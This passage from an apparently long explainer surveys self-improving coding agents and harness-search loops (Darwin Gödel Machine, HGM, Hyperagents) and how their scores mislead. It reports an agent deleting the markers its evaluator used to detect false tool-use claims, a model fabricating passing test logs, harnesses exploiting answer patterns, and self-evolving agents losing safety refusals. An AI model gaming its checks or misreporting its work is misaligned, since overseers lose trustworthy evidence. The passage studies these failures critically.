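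$$N = \frac{C}{k_0 - k_1}.$$

Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report what their searches cost. If each search cost $3,000, the IT support harness, which saves 65 cents per task, would break even after about 4,600 tasks, and the finance harness, which saves 4 cents per task, would break even after 75,000.

This calculation leaves out the value of better results. The default harness completed 23.3% of the IT support tasks at $1.23 per attempt, or about $5.28 per completed task. The new harness completed 43.7% at $0.58 per attempt, or about $1.33 per completed task. At that saving per completed task, a $3,000 search breaks even after about 760 completed tasks.

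A good harness can also let a cheaper model replace an expensive one. With AFlow's workflows, smaller models beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of its running cost. But a search that rewards only accuracy may make an agent slower or more expensive. In Evo-Bench, one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's changes required the agent to search the web at least three times per question. This tripled the running time, but the score stayed below the best version's.

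## Agents that edit their own code

In the searches over agent designs, a fixed proposer edits a separate agent, so after 20 rounds of Meta-Harness, Claude Code is no better at writing harnesses than at the start. A coding agent could instead edit its own harness, and the edited agent could then make the next edit. If the first edit also improved the agent's ability to edit, later improvements might come faster. SePO tried something similar with prompts and gained only 1.44 points, but an agent's code has much more that can be changed.

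### Rewriting only after a proof

The idea is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own starting code and its goal. The goal is a utility function, for example the expected total reward from now (time *t*) until the end of the machine's life (time *T*):

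$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The proof searcher generates replacement programs together with proofs about them, and it looks for a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the replacement now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

Once it finds one, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

An agent that keeps its current program also keeps searching for a better one. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

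The machine will still miss some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, and other proofs may take too long to find. It would be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the machine's subroutines is worth the moment the change takes, but most useful changes to an AI agent are harder to prove worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending partly on the model's training. A proof would have to predict how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool. The systems that people have built test their changes instead.

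### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a small system of this kind. Its central part is an improver, *I*, a program that takes a scoring function *u*, a current solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution. The first improver simply asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver's own score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks *D*:

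$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

An improver is a piece of code with a score, so it can serve as the input to an improver. STOP feeds each version to itself to get the next one:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

In the main experiment, the improver worked on programs for a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether certain unknown positions contain an odd number of 1s, but a few of the labels are wrong. The program has to label new strings correctly. With GPT-4, average results rose over the first three rounds, as the model rewrote the improver to use methods such as genetic algorithms. One improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other tasks. It scored 75.1% on a set of logic problems, compared with 21.2% for the original, but its smallest gain on the five tasks was only 1.5 points.

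With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, the same procedure made the improver worse. Self-editing evidently needs a model that can already make good edits. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that an improver may do better on other tasks without getting better at improving itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the idea to a complete coding agent. The first agent consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and edits files, but it can only display or overwrite a whole file at a time. The DGM then repeats these steps:

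1. **Choose a parent** from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the task's hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child** on 10 coding tasks, and then on 50 more if it does well enough. In the main experiment, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two gets another 140.
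5. **Add the child to the archive** if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

The parent rule gives each agent a weight, and the chance of choosing an agent is proportional to its weight. For an agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and *n* working children, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

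The DGM edits only part of itself. A separate model makes the diagnosis in step 2, using a prompt that the researchers wrote, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children also stay fixed. The DGM makes its edits between tests, whereas Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent as changing its own tools while it works on a task.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller programming tasks in several languages. Each run produced 80 new agents. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

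The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full-benchmark result is better evidence of general improvement, because the search did not use most of those tasks. Three Polyglot runs gave similar results, averaging 40.7% on the search tasks.

The changes included:

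- viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file
- replacing a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the file
- managing the conversation when it became too long for the model
- making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best
- using earlier attempts when writing later ones

Human engineers had already built features like these into coding agents. The final agent scored about the same on SWE-bench as the best open-source, hand-built agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced.

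Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the system gained 30 points when agents edited themselves and 19 when a fixed editor made the changes. The archive mattered more, since without it the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have deleted them. Each version made the same number of edits, but the full SWE-bench run cost about twice as much as the run with a fixed editor or the run without an archive.

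The gains carried over to other settings to very different degrees:

| Search | Tested on | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
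| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains in the last two rows amount to about three tasks out of 225 and could easily be due to chance. Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent from a search that used only Python tasks did about as well in other languages as an agent from a search that used tasks in all the languages.

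The DGM also produced an agent that gamed its metric in a side experiment on hallucination, which is one reason to be careful with scores from any similar loop.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, but a good agent may have poor descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge an agent by its clade instead, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Their estimate of an agent's potential is the share of tests that its whole clade has passed:

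$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by the clade of } a}{\text{tests taken by the clade of } a}.$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) from the combined test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, but its two children pass only 20 and 16. Agent B passes 24, and its children pass 33 and 36. A's clade has passed 66 of 180 tests, or 37%, while B's has passed 93 of 180, or 52%, so HGM would usually build on B rather than A. It chooses by randomly drawing a plausible success rate for each clade and picking the highest. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so new branches can still be chosen.

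Wang and colleagues prove that knowing an agent's true CMP would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that proofs use no resources, and that tests are repeatable. HGM has only an estimate of CMP, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its choices are optimal.

HGM also decides after each test whether to run another test or create a new agent, whereas the DGM gives each new agent a whole batch of tests, even if the agent fails the first nine.

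Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and SICA, another coding agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) states that SICA edits its own full codebase. Each method could run 800 tests and used newer models than the original DGM experiments did.

| Method | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
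| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM beats the DGM by about two tasks on each benchmark, a lead too small to mean much. The time saving is much clearer, although some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from judging agents by their clades.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading hand-built agent, scored 39.6% on those tasks with the same model.

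### Making the editing procedure editable

HGM changes which agent gets edited. A separate problem is that the DGM's diagnosis prompt is fixed and written for improving coding ability, so it is little help when the agent's job is to judge research papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits in one program. Each edit can change either part, including the procedure for making later edits. The system keeps the DGM's archive, and the rules for testing agents and choosing parents stay fixed in the main experiments.

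Zhang and colleagues tried this on two jobs at once. The agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper, and it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task for the robot, while the final test required a reward for raising its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
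|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did at least as well as the hand-adapted DGM, though the difference isn't statistically significant. The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. On Polyglot, where the original DGM already worked, hyperagents improved about as much as the original DGM had, from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

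Some of the edits improved how the system tracked its own search. It wrote code to record scores across generations and show whether they were rising, and it added a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, it recorded in this memory that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, and that version 64 was more balanced. It tried to combine their strengths, but version 66 was too lenient and accepted 94% of papers. The system recorded the mistake and wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

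### Giving the editor better evidence

Two systems from later in 2026 focus on the information used to make each edit. In the earlier DGM and HGM, an edit is usually based on one failed attempt at one task. Such a failure can have many possible causes, so the editor may fix something unrelated.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison to HGM. The first shows an agent its attempts at two different tasks. If it stopped without running the tests both times, that habit is a more likely cause of failure than anything peculiar to either task. The second shows a failing agent how an agent from another branch handled the same task. The failing agent can adapt the other's approach but doesn't copy its code. To allow more such comparisons, MGM favours tasks that some earlier agent has failed.

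Both systems used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had 200 tests and 24 edits per search. The first two rows below show scores on the benchmarks used in the searches. The other rows show scores for the finished harnesses on new benchmarks or with new models.

| Test | Start | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot harness on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
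| Polyglot harness on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

MGM scored highest in every row, and its agent also scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few searches and mostly used sets of 60 tasks. One of their results suggests how much scores can vary between searches. On Polyglot, MGM without comparisons between branches scored 74.6%, lower than HGM, which uses neither kind of comparison.

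*HGM-Dual* deals with tasks where coding skill doesn't help much. In its experiments, agents planned trips of up to seven days or filled a shopping basket while meeting many conditions. After 4,000 test plans, ordinary HGM had raised the share of fully correct trips only from 25.0% to 30.4% and hadn't changed the share of correct baskets. In the shopping search, 42% of ordinary HGM's edits repeated a combination of targets it had already tried, and 19% addressed a type of error that the parent agent hadn't made.

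HGM-Dual replaces self-editing with a separate editor, GPT-5.4, to improve an agent that runs on GPT-5.4-mini. The editor receives a summary of each ancestor's changes and their results. It normally writes three children, one with a general improvement and two aimed at the parent's most common errors, and the archive keeps the best one.

| Method | Correct trips | Correct baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 25.0% | 50.8% |
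| HGM | 30.4% | 50.8% |
| HGM with a separate editor | 56.3% | 60.8% |
| HGM-Dual | 64.4% | 66.7% |

For trips, switching to a separate editor suited to the task brought a much larger gain than the summaries and targeted children. The summaries still helped, raising the share of edits that improved on the parent from 31% to 41%. Testing was expensive, at roughly $500 to $1,000 per thousand trips with the improved agents.

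### Does a better agent become a better editor?

Zhang and colleagues built the DGM on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at editing itself, since editing is a coding task. Self-editing added 11 points on SWE-bench, which supports this assumption. The share of child agents that could still edit code also supports it, since it was 51.3% in the full DGM and 32.5% with a fixed editor. However, the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where the agents did edit themselves, so self-editing alone doesn't explain the difference.

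The HGM experiments suggest that the link is weak even in coding. Wang and colleagues compared the scores that the DGM uses to choose parents with the best results those parents' descendants achieved. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match. HGM's estimates, which leave out the branch containing the best descendant, reached 0.78 and 0.63. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51. None of these figures measures editing skill directly, because a child inherits its parent's code and can score well even if the latest edit did nothing.

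*Hyperagents* contains a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues took an editor *M*, stopped it from changing, and let it produce up to *k* new versions of a task agent *A*. The editor's score is the gain from *A* to the best new version, *A*\*:

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(A^*) - \text{score}(A).$$

The task was to grade solutions to olympiad maths problems, which the earlier runs hadn't involved. Each editor had 50 attempts.

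| Editor | Starting task agent | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| From the hand-adapted DGM | From the hand-adapted DGM | 0.00 |
| Original | From hyperagents | 0.10 |
| From hyperagents | Original | 0.62 |
| From hyperagents | From hyperagents | 0.63 |

The agents from the hand-adapted DGM had become much better at reviewing papers and designing rewards, but no better at improving a maths grader. The editors from the hyperagent runs had become better at this, and they kept their advantage when paired with the original task agent. This is the best evidence in these papers that a loop can improve its own ability to improve. The size of the gain is less informative, because the original task agent again scored zero for answering in the wrong format, so an editor could gain a lot at once by fixing the format. The original editor usually failed to do even that in 50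 attempts.

Recursive improvement in the stronger sense would mean that the gains per step grow as the editor gets better. None of the runs in these papers shows this. When Zhang and colleagues let the whole hyperagent system continue on maths grading for 200 steps, it reached 0.640 starting from the improved agents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that could be chance. They write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. HGM-Dual's overall score for trips rose by 7.4 points in the first 1,000 tests, about 2 in the next 1,000, and about 2 in the last 2,000. Its editor never changes, so these shrinking gains show how quickly a search runs out of easy improvements but provide little evidence about recursion.

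Gains can shrink even as the editor gets better, because the easiest fixes tend to come first and no agent can score above 100%. There may also be a limit to what edits can achieve while the weights stay fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that self-editing can't take a system beyond what its fixed resources make computable. A fairer test would take editors from several points in one long run and give each the same starting agent, new task and number of attempts. If each editor beat the previous one by a larger margin, the improvement would be speeding up. The *Hyperagents* experiment compares the original editor with only one later editor from each run, so it can't show whether improvement is speeding up.

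## When the score misleads: chance, overfitting and gamed tests

A search loop keeps the candidates that score highest, but the highest-scoring candidate isn't always the best. It may have been lucky, relied on quirks of the search tasks, or interfered with the test. A candidate can also get better at the scored tasks while getting worse at something nobody measured.

### Luck and selection

A system that solves a fraction *p* of all tasks of some kind will rarely score exactly *p* on a sample of *n* of them. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

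$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a true accuracy of 70% and 50 tasks, the standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. About a third of scores will be off by more than that, and halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

Picking a winner adds a bias. Suppose a loop writes 20 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 70%. Their scores scatter around 70%, and the loop keeps the highest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the winner's expected score is about

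$$70 + 1.87 \times 6.5 \approx 82.$$

The loop appears to have gained 12 points, although every candidate is equally good. The table shows how many points the winner gains from luck alone when every candidate's true accuracy is again 70%.

| Tasks in the test | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

Real searches usually inflate scores by less than this, because similar candidates tend to pass and fail the same tasks, and luck they all share doesn't help one beat the others.

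Testing the winner on held-out tasks removes the bias. On 50 new tasks, its expected score is 70% again, because the luck that made it win doesn't carry over. The new score still has an error of 6.5 points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the new tasks play no part in the choice. If the developer runs all 20 candidates on them and keeps the best, the winning score is biased upward again.

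The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot score fell from 38.0% on the 50 search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which fits this pattern. With a true accuracy of 30.7%, the standard error on 50 tasks is 6.5 points, so picking the best of 80 agents could easily explain the drop, but not the gain that remained on the full benchmark.

Testing the winner on fresh tasks corrects its score, but doesn't show whether another run of the same search would do as well. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three strategies for evolving programs on five tasks, varying the number and length of independent runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst after a single run was the best after forty. In *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), performance collapsed in three of five unconstrained runs of a prompt search, so a developer who ran it once could easily have deployed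 a worse prompt. The paper also found no gain from four families of prompt optimizer on strong reasoning models.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports tests of six optimizers on eight models, with three runs per setting and a total cost of about $800. GEPA raised the average score of six models, while no optimizer raised GPT-5.6's. Some of the improvements that passed the significance test are probably luck, because testing 48 combinations at the 5% level without correction should produce two or three false positives even if no optimizer works.

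### Overfitting to the search tasks

A prompt or harness overfits if it exploits patterns in the search tasks that other tasks don't share. Repeating the test on the same tasks won't reveal this, because the patterns are still there.

Some gains hold on unseen examples. *promptolution* (2025) tested five prompt optimizers with the open model Gemma3-27B on school maths and on classifying film reviews by sentiment. Most clearly beat an unoptimized prompt on unseen examples, by up to 15 points, but GEPA did not on sentiment and OPRO did not on maths. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) found large gaps between validation and test scores on IFBench and AIME-2025. It also found that a simple control, which gives the prompt writer randomly chosen examples, came close to the more complex methods on tasks where the main difficulty was the output format. GEPA kept an advantage on some reasoning tasks.

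Harnesses have more room to overfit because code can store answers and rules. *EMHO* (2026) evolved harnesses for navigation and object handling. In later rounds, the search score sometimes held steady or rose while the held-out score stalled or fell. The final harnesses still beat the original on held-out tasks, so some of the gain was real, but stopping earlier might have produced better ones.

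Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of a gain is overfitting. They split the gain on the search tasks, Δ*S*, into three parts:

$$\Delta S = O + T + G.$$

*O* is overfitting, measured as the drop in score when the shortcuts in the new harness are disabled. *T* is the gain the original harness gets when it uses as much computing as the new one, for example by answering several times and taking a vote. *G* is whatever remains. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person checks its proposals. The agent can miss some, so the measured *O* is a minimum and *G* a maximum.

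They applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, including Meta-Harness. In four, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Results varied greatly between benchmarks, as these examples from Meta-Harness show:

| Benchmark | Model | Gain on search tasks | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
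|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100.0 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Research maths (LiveMath) | Qwen3.5-4B | 51.4 points | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Creative answers (CREATE) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9 units | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | Qwen3-30B | 33.3 points | 0% | 6% | 94% |

In the first row, the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, solved every search task and never called the model. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had written a rule-based program with a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object. The program also scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including types that were not in the search, probably because Opus had prior knowledge of the benchmark. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the search. The program solves ALFWorld, but it matches fixed phrases, so a small change in the tasks' wording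 could break it.

In 21 of the 35 LiveMath search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and the option stating this was always the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern, and one added an instruction to pick that option without solving the problem. The held-out questions had the same pattern. The harness for the smallest model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with this kind of option, but only 22 of the other 71. Without this breakdown, its overall held-out score of 60% would have looked like good evidence of mathematical ability.

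Testing on held-out tasks reveals many inflated gains, but it can't expose a shortcut that works on those tasks too. Excluding ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues found that the gain shrank on held-out tasks in 13 of 15 cases. It was less than half as large in eight and negative in four. Two of the harnesses that got worse were for SWE-bench, where the analysis had found no overfitting, so either it missed some shortcuts or the original gains were partly luck.

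A common safeguard is to choose the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks. This raised average held-out scores by about eight points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench but by less than one on LiveMath, and it lowered the held-out score in six of 16 cases.

The most informative tests use tasks that differ more from those in the search. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), four rounds of search on three tasks about optimizing computer systems produced a harness that also helped on similar tasks and with another model, but brought no clear gain on unrelated tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks, so a trick specific to one benchmark is less useful, and then tests on five others. *HarnessCompass* (2026) stays within SWE-bench Verified but searches on only 50 tasks and keeps 450 for the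 test, which reduces the standard error to about two points.

### Comparisons at equal computing

A search runs the model many times, and giving the original system more attempts may work as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built systems for evolving code with two simple methods, one that samples programs independently and one that samples them in sequence. In all four domains, at least one simple method matched or beat the purpose-built system on the same budget. Taking the better of two results slightly favors the simple methods, but the finding still makes it hard to attribute the gains to the evolutionary search.

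Wang and colleagues, who criticised Meta-Harness for searching and testing on the same tasks, ran a similar comparison of harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used a different search method and three models, and allowed five attempts per task. When no test was available to identify a correct answer, the original harness averaged 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%. Running the original harness five times and letting the model choose the best attempt gave 72.3%.

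With the tests available, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks in one attempt, while the original harness solved 82.0% in five attempts. Most of that gap comes from the different number of attempts. The harness search reached 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed.

They then searched on 45 tasks, used 10 to choose a harness and kept 34 for the final test. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test on only 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but this result rules out gains close to those often reported on the tasks used for the search.

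Repeated attempts multiply the model calls needed for every future task, while a good harness needs only one search. Harness changes did help on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games with no instructions. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its tools, skills and memory during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same budget of 2,000 actions. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the games' difficulty, unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. But the model was adapting each harness to a single game, so the result is little evidence of whether such changes transfer.

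### Tampering with the test

During work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call without using any tool. In one case, it wrote a log showing that every test had passed, though it had run none of them. Sakana AI was one of the groups behind the system, and its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such logs became part of the model's input, so the model later treated the code as tested.

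Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. The evaluator counted a false claim if the markers appeared in text the model had written itself. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding false claims and up to 2 if it also used tools properly.

After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing imitation tool calls from the output. Another had a perfect score after only two edits because it had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The false claims continued, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change, so they could read the edit responsible.

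An agent that can edit its own tests is especially dangerous because the search loop can't distinguish a better agent from a broken test, and breaking the test may be easier than solving the problem. The loop is then more likely to choose an agent that broke its test as a parent. Its descendants inherit the broken test, so their scores no longer show whether they are improving. A prompt optimizer with a separate evaluator can also find a prompt that exploits a weak test, but it can't disable the test for every later candidate.

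Hiding the test from the agent reduces gaming. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for false claims, and found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see them. But hiding the test wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the code that supplied the markers. It would be safer for software outside the agent's control to record which tools the agent used. AlphaEvolve's search for a tiling rule was close to this, since the evaluator timed the kernel itself.

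### Requirements and safeguards outside the score

A loop can also damage useful behavior that the score doesn't measure, even without tampering with the test. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on questions whose answers also had to follow unscored rules. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points while the share of answers with valid citations fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Most of the damage occurred because the new prompts made the model reason before answering, and many responses hit the 200-token limit before they reached the required output. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those failures disappeared and the remaining loss was below one point.

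The score often leaves out safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that keeps its weights fixed but summarises lessons from its past attempts and adds them to later prompts. After three rounds on ordinary software tasks, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

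They also used AFlow to improve a workflow on ordinary programming problems. The original workflow already carried out more than half of harmful requests, and the search cut its refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless. It wrote three answers and combined or chose among them, but this step tended to favour the most detailed one. For a harmful request, that could mean choosing working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

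An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the episode in memory. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

Two simple fixes raised refusal rates, but neither came close to restoring them to their original levels. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step raised that workflow's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

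*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each assistant first did ordinary tasks and updated itself. The researchers then froze it and compared it with a version that had never updated, on tasks that could be completed safely. With three recent models, the updated assistants completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but also had safety failures that the versions that hadn't updated didn't. One assistant learned from feedback to include more detail and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need.

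These results show that harmless-looking updates can cause such failures, but not how common the failures are, because Das and colleagues deliberately searched for them and chose safety tasks that the unchanged assistant had already passed. They also found that the models' written reasoning often gave warning of a failure, and that a monitor that read it could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

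### Abilities lost as a harness grows

An agent can also get worse at old tasks when someone else adds to its harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding tools, written procedures or specialist agents in stages. The model and the old tasks stayed the same, and everything those tasks needed remained available, so any consistent drop in performance came from the larger set of options.

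The loss is the change in performance on old tasks between the stage that introduced them and the final stage. The largest losses were 5.3% with added tools, 4.0% with added procedures and 34.7% with added specialist agents. The 34.7% figure comes from a setting in which a lead agent had to delegate all its work and the number of specialists grew from two to 24. The agent solved only about 5% of tasks in that setting, so this relative loss amounts to one or two tasks and is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

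The records of failed tasks make the effect more believable. On a larger set of office tasks, the lead agent's choice of specialists changed about twice as much on tasks it could no longer solve as on tasks it still could. It rarely failed because it called new, irrelevant specialists, and more often because it stopped calling ones that had been part of its earlier success.

More options can also help. On the office tasks, an agent succeeded 26.0% of the time with only the tools each task required and 30.2% of the time with the whole growing set of tools, though it used nearly three times as many tokens with the whole set.

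Ke and colleagues used GEPA and Meta-Harness to adapt the agent to each new stage as tools were added, but this didn't reliably solve the problem. Both methods more than made up for the losses on old tasks, but on the harder of the two task sets they made the agent worse at new ones, by 28.5% with GEPA and 11.1% with Meta-Harness. A developer who keeps changing a harness therefore needs separate scores for old and new tasks, since an average can hide a loss in either.

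## Does a search loop do the same job as training?

None of the loops described so far does the job of pre-training, which gives a model its command of language, its general knowledge and most of its skills. But a developer who wants a finished model to do better at one kind of work can often choose between post-training and a search loop, as in the comparison of GRPO with GEPA. Search loops are most comparable to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples.

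### Property by property

| Property | Fine-tuning | Search loop |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Error or reward on a set of examples | Score on a set of tasks |
| Updates | Many small changes to some or all weights | Tens or hundreds of candidates, each kept or rejected |
| Lasting product | New weights | A new prompt, program or harness |
| Held-out tasks | Gains often carry over, with some overfitting | Gains often carry over, with some overfitting |
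| Breadth | Can affect everything the model does | Affects only work that goes through the new harness |
| Readability | Millions or billions of numbers | Text and code |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo completely, hard to undo in part | Often possible to delete a single rule |
| Cost per later use | Usually unchanged | Higher or lower, depending on the harness |

The two methods differ little on the first four properties. The company with 50 sorted support messages could use them to fine-tune the model or to search for a prompt, and it would judge either result by its accuracy on new messages. A prompt saved in a file also lasts as long as saved weights do.

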